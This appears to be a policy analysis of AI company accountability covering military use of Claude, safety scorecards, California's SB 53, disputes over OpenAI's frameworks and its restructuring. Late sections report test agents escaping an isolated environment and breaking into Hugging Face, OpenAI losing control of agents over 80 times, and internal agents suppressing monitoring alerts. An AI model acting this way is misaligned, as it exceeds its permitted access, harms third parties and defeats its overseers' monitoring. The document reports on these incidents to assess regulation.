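On 28 February 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The institute's evidence sheet lists 175 to 180 dead, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, while its introduction mentions around 120 children. *The Washington Post* reported that Claude, which the military used through a targeting system called Maven, may have been involved in choosing the target. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. The American military was still investigating when the institute finished collecting evidence in June.

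Secrecy weakens accountability here more than a contract could. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, so even the company's chief executive couldn't supply the facts outsiders would need. He added that the reported use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

That answer may well be correct, which is a problem with the red lines. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's research, told Krishan that the red lines cover kinds of use, not outcomes. Claude could contribute to a terrible mistake without Anthropic breaking any promise. Critics can object to the standard but can't accuse the company of failing to meet it.

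The people most affected were also foreigners, who can't vote in American elections and weren't Anthropic's customers. Grant and Keohane warned that even democratic governments are biased against people outside their borders. On the weekend of the strike, American users were rewarding Anthropic for its stand on surveillance and weapons, before they could have known about its possible link to the strike.

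Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" but still gave the company the best grade for Current Harms. If reviewers gave all nine indicators in that domain equal weight, a company's military record would make up less than 2% of its overall score. Because military work affects the score so little, the Index puts almost no pressure on companies over it.

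### Mistral and the low grades

Mistral, a French company, came last in the Index. European governments value it as an alternative to American suppliers, and Mistral presents its defence work as a contribution to European independence. It has contracts with the armed forces of France, Luxembourg and Singapore. In May 2026 it announced a five-year partnership with Airbus that includes Airbus's defence business.

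Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He argues that a defence ministry has much more legitimacy than a technology supplier to decide how to use a model, and he has called people who object "ideologues". His argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not Mensch. But voters in France have no say over how a foreign army uses Mistral's models, and an elected government can still use a model badly. Whether Mistral should test its models for dangerous abilities before selling them to anyone is also a separate question from who should decide how they are used.

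Government support doesn't explain very well why Mistral ignores its critics. Defence makes up only 10–15% of its revenue, and governments had asked for the promise it made at Seoul to publish a safety framework. The institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI, which is a simpler explanation for why the company has no framework and didn't answer the survey.

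A comparison among American companies supports the same conclusion. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A year later, the first three took the top three places in the Index and xAI failed. If a large government contract were enough to make a company careless about safety or its grades, the other three should have done much worse.

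Lack of engagement therefore explains the low grades better than state backing does. It isn't a complete explanation, because the Index's grades partly measure engagement. Wealth may matter too. Tegmark told Krishan that he didn't know whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest companies and had worked on AI the longest.

State backing could still help a company ignore watchdogs. If a ministry wants a European supplier, Mistral can tell it that there are few alternatives, and the ministry may not ask about safety frameworks. But a government customer could also make a published framework a condition of its next contract, which Mistral would find much harder to ignore than a failing grade.

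## Does reputation count for more when the law stands behind it?

A ministry that wants a safety framework from one supplier can require one in the contract. California went further with SB 53, which since January 2026 has required every large developer of advanced models to publish a framework and follow it. The Legislature wrote in the act's opening findings that the major companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

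A company that breaks a safety promise may now be breaking the law as well as damaging its reputation. Critics who catch it can take their evidence to an official with the power to investigate, so they don't have to rely on customers or recruits to care.

### What companies must disclose, and to whom

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must explain in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The act lets each company decide what those approaches are. A California Legislature analysis called the act's approach "very light-touch".

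*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sets out the reasoning. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so lawmakers let them design the precautions but give public bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

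| What a large developer must disclose | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | Before or at release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
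| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency |

Only the framework and the model reports can directly affect a company's reputation, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries, and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

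The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether a large developer is following its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works similarly. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter write a framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk, so regulators get much more information than journalists do.

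California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. If F is the penalty and q is the chance that the state wins it once a breach becomes known, a company thinking only about money will keep its promise when

p × (L + q × F) > G

In the earlier example of a $40 million gain and a $100 million loss, a $1 million fine that is certain to follow exposure lowers the chance of exposure needed to deter a breach from 40% to 39.6%. OpenAI was earning $20 billion a year in late 2025, so $1 million was about 26 minutes of its revenue.

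Several violations would cost more. But if a breach harmed only outsiders and lost the company no business, the state would have to win more than 40 maximum fines to outweigh a $40 million gain. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A 7% chance of paying that much would outweigh the same $40 million gain.

SB 53's fines are probably too small to deter a large company, so the act has to rely mainly on exposing breaches and on whatever damage a company suffers when people learn that it broke the law.

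### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A watchdog tried to use SB 53 within six weeks of its taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for a new coding model, the first it had treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough for the rating, but it couldn't rule this out and chose to be cautious.

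OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safeguards for a model rated "High" for cybersecurity. Some make it harder for hackers to misuse the model, and others protect against the model itself, in case it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the second kind. If that is true, OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 had just made binding.

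OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card. On that reading, the extra safeguards were needed only when a model had both high hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

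Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. It had therefore been cautious when unsure about the model's hacking ability, but had favoured release when unsure about its autonomy. In its defence, the model had crossed the thresholds on the hacking tests, and OpenAI said the autonomy tests had not shown a problem.

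The law poses problems for both OpenAI and the state. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now contains the disclosure rules. Its good-faith defence covers misleading statements but not the separate duty to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might not excuse OpenAI. But to show that OpenAI broke the framework, the state would first have to establish the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote.

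The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it doesn't seem to have announced any outcome since. So ten months after the complaint, the public still doesn't know whether OpenAI broke the law.

The legal accusation had mixed effects on OpenAI's reputation. A possible first violation of a new law made a better news story than another disputed promise. But accusing a company of breaking the law also requires more care, and Fortune changed its headline and moved OpenAI's denial higher in the article. Without an official finding, a customer who read the story had to choose between two confident, incompatible interpretations.

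### A restructuring that needed permission

Attorneys general had much more influence over OpenAI when the company needed something from them. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a business under the non-profit's control. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control. OpenAI was based in California and registered in Delaware, so the attorneys general of both states could try to block the plan.

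In April 2025 a coalition that included former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking both attorneys general to stop OpenAI's restructuring and keep the non-profit in charge. In May, after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

In September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that the recent deaths of young people who had used its chatbot were "unacceptable", and that their offices would enforce the company's duty to deploy AI safely, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that by the end of the month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, felt "encouraged" by the company's response.

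In October 2025 the two officials let OpenAI become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, on 20 conditions. Among them:

- directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security
- the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release
- within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair must sit only on the non-profit's board
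- the company must publish a report on its mission every year

The campaigners had kept the non-profit in control, but they lost a cap on investors' profits and considered the restructuring "a major loss for the public". Nobody can say how much they influenced the result, because the attorneys general would have had to review the plan anyway.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) published a review of all 20 conditions.

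| Verdict | Number of conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Directors receive training on their duties |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers |
| Potentially non-compliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | A second director sits only on the non-profit's board |

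The reviewers could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the conditions, though they didn't find a definite breach. The contract that gives the committee its powers is secret. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there was no public sign that it had dedicated staff.

The best evidence that the committee matters is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. This is significant because bad press hadn't persuaded Google or xAI to hold back a model in 2025. However, the details of the delays aren't public, and the committee existed before the deal, so the deal's conditions may not have caused them.

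On 9 September OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the non-profit's board but not the company's, which met the condition on a second director about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published about a year after the deal, still concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control "but not the intent", because nine of the 11 directors sit on both boards. The criticism is fair, but the attorneys general share the blame because they asked for only one more independent director.

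The *Report Card* also criticised OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams in about two years, though none of the 20 conditions required the company to keep them.

Opponents of the restructuring wrote both reviews, so they were looking for failures. (Calvin, one of the people OpenAI had subpoenaed, co-wrote the Not For Private Gain review.) Even so, their findings show that OpenAI met the condition that had a number and a deadline. Outsiders can't tell whether it met the far more important condition that directors consider only the mission, because they would need to know what the directors were thinking.

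### The break-in that fell outside the law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident didn't trigger SB 53's disclosure rules.

Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. AI agents can break into another company's systems without meeting any of these conditions.

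OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, although SB 53 did not require it to. But it would have struggled to keep the incident quiet, because Hugging Face had already published its own account of the attack and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards.

Publicity quickly drew in officials whose authority didn't depend on SB 53. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, relying on press coverage and Hugging Face's account. They warned that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop running that kind of test.

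California opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, demanded evidence from OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older and broader than SB 53.

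Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, voluntary promises will have some legal force even where no AI law covers them. The possible penalties are also larger than SB 53's. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

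According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. No scorecard could have uncovered this. Bonta says the company otherwise answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. It also complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

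OpenAI has a point, because Anthropic and Meta had incidents too, though Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's the most serious. The complaint also uses OpenAI's candour. Bonta's evidence includes the company's October announcement that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude that they are safer saying nothing. A law requiring all of them to report such failures would remove most of the advantage of staying silent, but SB 53 doesn't yet do so.

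### Why did OpenAI ask for a tougher law?

On 21 August OpenAI publicly asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Under its proposal, developers would need stronger security throughout development and would have to watch for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security and reaching its confidential data. OpenAI had opposed a stricter bill in 2024 and hadn't supported SB 53 until the governor signed it.

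*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a warning from Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, that the extra costs of stricter rules could form a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules and told the governor that start-ups often couldn't absorb the cost of compliance. But SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, so most start-ups would be unaffected unless California extended those duties to smaller firms. Kimura sells the kind of product that stricter rules would require, and he also said the protections might be necessary anyway.

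Publicity is a more convincing selfish motive. The Next Web cites a Business Insider journalist's view that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. California's legislature was also in the last days of its session, so OpenAI could ask for a tougher law with little risk of getting one that year.

OpenAI did, however, slow its work. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and restarted its largest training run only on 28 August. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted the company as citing "great cost and delays" to its research. This was a bigger concession than any that Google, xAI or Meta made immediately after their scandals. But OpenAI had also just learned that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, so it had reason to slow down even without outside scrutiny.

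OpenAI could have settled much of the argument by promising to monitor its models during training whether or not the law changed, but The Next Web found that it hadn't said whether it would. Calvin was amused by the company's account of its past support for SB 53, but he welcomed its request for a rule on training because many policymakers hadn't yet realised that a model could be dangerous before its release. He is probably right that the proposal matters more than the motive, since the rule would bind OpenAI too.

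### Will companies promise less?

Once a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to remove any promise it might not keep. OpenAI may be an early example. In May 2026 it kept its Preparedness Framework but published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. Not For Private Gain called the second document a "watered-down" version of the first.

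| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for legal compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with critical abilities | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | Work with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | "May solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards | No such role |
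| Models for internal use | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI published the new document three months after the Midas Project's complaint. The complaint may have made OpenAI's lawyers more careful, but the company also needed a document that would satisfy the EU.

Companies now have a legal reason to avoid the firm commitments that scorecards reward. SaferAI gives more credit for firm commitments, but a company is much harder to sue if it says only that it "may" do something. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives companies a similar reason to be vague, since OpenAI's main defence was that its wording was unclear.

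A company still takes a legal risk if it moves its strongest promises into a voluntary policy, advertises that policy and then ignores it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. Bonta's lawsuit also relies on assurances that OpenAI gave outside any legal framework. However, a prosecutor would find it easier to prove the breach of a specific rule.

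The law has probably also raised the lowest standards. xAI and Meta updated their frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, and neither had a strong voluntary record to lose. Liability could therefore improve the promises of the least careful companies while weakening those of the most careful. This is a guess, because the evidence for weakening comes from critics' reading of one company's documents.

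Legislators could limit the damage by specifying the minimum a framework must contain, such as a numerical danger threshold for each major risk or a firm duty to use outside testers. A company could then no longer reduce its legal risk by promising less than the minimum, but it would still have little legal reason to promise more.
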